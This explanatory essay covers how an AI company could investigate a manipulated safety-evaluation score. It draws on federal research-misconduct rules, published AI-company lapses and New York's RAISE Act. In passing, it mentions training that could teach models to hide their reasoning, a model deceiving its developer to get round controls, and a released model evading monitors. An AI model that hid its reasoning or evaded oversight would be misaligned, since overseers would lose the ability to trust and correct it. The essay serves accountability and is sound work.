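Under the federal rule, the accused gets the allegations in writing. The investigators must interview everyone likely to have relevant information, including witnesses the accused suggests, and record the interviews. The accused can't sit in on witness interviews but gets the transcripts. Later, the accused also gets the draft report and access to the evidence behind it. Nobody may make a finding about intent during the preliminary inquiry.

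The engineer explains that the product lead had told her the computing budget would run out by Friday. She thought a shorter limit was acceptable and stated it on the report's methods page. The version history shows that the product lead deleted that statement an hour before the draft went to the reviewers.

The rule requires investigators to follow up leads like this and to notify any newly accused person. The product lead says he was shortening a long report. But in a message secured on the first day, he warned a colleague that the reviewers would reopen the whole test if they saw the limit. The committee concludes that he probably knew the report would misrepresent how the team had run the test, and it finds falsification.

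The engineer broke the test plan but hid nothing, so the committee corrects her without finding misconduct. If she asks, the company should also help restore her reputation, for instance by telling everyone who knew of the allegation that she has been cleared. The federal rule requires reasonable efforts of this kind.

An early confession wouldn't have settled the case, because the rule also requires a signed statement of what the person falsified and which records that affected. The institution must then explain how it knows the confession covers everything. Otherwise a junior employee could take the blame for a manager, or someone could admit to altering one report to stop a search that would find others.

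The institution has the burden of proof, and under the eCFR it must give due consideration to credible evidence of honest error. A preponderance of the evidence is still a low standard for ending a career, because a committee that was only 55 per cent sure in each case would be wrong nearly half the time. An AI company could accept a preponderance of the evidence for removing someone from safety testing but require stronger evidence for dismissal.

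### Whether to stop the release

The company should delay the launch if the disputed score could change the decision. Here the drafts' scores are on opposite sides of the threshold, so the company should wait for the rerun before launching. If the scores had been 24 and 16 per cent, the company could investigate without delaying the launch, provided that nothing cast doubt on the higher figure.

Placing a hold doesn't require accusing anyone. The federal rule limits who may learn the names of the people involved, but it expressly lets an institution acknowledge that data may be unreliable. The committee can tell staff that the hacking score needs another test without mentioning the engineer.

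If the model is already on sale, the company should act as though the higher score were correct until the rerun is finished. It could switch on the stronger safeguards, or restrict hacking-related uses if those safeguards aren't ready. Withdrawing the model would disrupt customers who had nothing to do with the problem, so it makes sense only if lesser measures can't contain the danger.

After the rerun, the company should replace the score in every document that used it, show the old figure beside the new one, and review earlier reports that the product lead edited. Anthropic made a similar correction in April 2026, when it revised a risk assessment of its Mythos Preview model. In the new version's list of changes, Anthropic clarified that attack tests had covered one key component of a monitoring system, not the whole.

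### What companies have disclosed about their own lapses

AI companies have published some accounts of their own failures, though none of those below describes an employee gaming a test. The policy updates page of Anthropic (2026) includes a review from October 2024 of the first year under its safety framework. It lists four lapses:

- The company finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
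- It replaced the tasks named in the policy for testing a model's autonomy without updating the policy, which was ambiguous on whether it had to.
- Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.
- Tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. It began tracking gaps in elicitation, but responded to the late tests by extending the testing interval to six months, arguing that rushed tests would be worse. That may be right, but people will reasonably question a company that relaxes a rule after breaking it. The elicitation gap deserves the most attention because it would have made models look safer. Anthropic had already disclosed it in an internal report, which is evidence against concealment, but the company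 was investigating itself.

A larger failure came to light in August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes how a setting meant for internal use had switched off the filters and their logging on the platforms where contractors rate the model's answers. This lasted eleven months and affected about 50,000 people.

Anthropic searched the transcripts with one of its models, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from contractors whose job was to attack the model. Staff read all of the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the contractors' 378, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

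The small sample is a weakness because Anthropic also acknowledged that a malicious person could probably have got one of those attack-testing jobs. If ten of the 378 transcripts had shown real misuse, a sample of 30 would have missed all ten about 43 per cent of the time.

Anthropic also corrected its February risk rating, saying it should have been "low" rather than "very low" because it had overlooked these platforms in the first report. An investigation should end with this kind of correction even when nobody acted in bad faith.

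Another disclosure was that training had accidentally rewarded or penalised models for their written reasoning, which could teach them to hide what they are doing. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* treats this as a process failure, but says the incidents aren't representative of Anthropic's safety work because keeping the reasoning readable had not been a top priority. Repetition matters in any investigation because someone who knows of a fault and ignores it can't call the next instance an honest error.

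In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi, 2026) was grateful for the disclosures and took them as a mildly good sign, assuming Anthropic had not left out the worst, which outsiders can't check. The Next Web noted that no rival had published anything comparable about its safeguards, though OpenAI disclosed six safety incidents the following month. A company may report more lapses because it looks harder for them.

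### Duties to report outside the company

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Public.law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee it (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to this office within 72 hours.

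The amended text from the New York State Senate defines four kinds of incident. Three involve actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it.

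Gaming a test doesn't fit any of these definitions, so the hypothetical company wouldn't have to report the product lead. But the act requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results when they release a model. Like California's SB 53, it bans materially false or misleading statements about these risks. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and can also take action when a company fails to follow its own framework.

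If the company had published the 26 per cent score before anyone suspected a problem, it might be able to rely on an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Its defence would be much weaker if it did not correct the figure after the rerun.

An investigation can also uncover an incident that the company has to report, such as a released model that has been evading its monitors. The 72-hour reporting deadline starts running when the company determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The company therefore can't postpone the report by keeping the investigation open, but it can amend the report later. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. California allows 15 days for an ordinary incident report, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act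 Comparison Chart* (2026).

The research rules are stricter about suspected misconduct itself. A university must notify the Office of Research Integrity by the day a full investigation begins, and immediately if public safety is at risk or the research should stop. An AI company could voluntarily give its external auditor the same notice.

### The cost of a wrong accusation

Suppose a company compares 40 pairs of draft scores in a year and all the changes are honest. Luck alone would produce a *z* of 1.75 or more, in either direction, in about three of them. If the company accused someone each time, it would harm three innocent people and teach the rest to avoid recording changes.

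Full investigations are also expensive. The government's estimates for universities include 300 hours for interviews, 160 for the final report, and 320 for assessing the allegation, securing the records and conducting the inquiry. These total 780 hours, or about $87,000 at its rate of $111 an hour. Three such cases would occupy one person for more than a year. Comparing the paired results and reading the change log might take an afternoon, and would clear up many cases before anyone has to name a suspect.

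If a company treats every lapse as misconduct, staff have a reason to hide small mistakes, and disclosures like Anthropic's in 2024 become less likely. When evaluations finish three days late, the company should record the delay as a lapse and make someone responsible for preventing a repeat. It should treat the delay as a misconduct case if somebody changes the date in the report.
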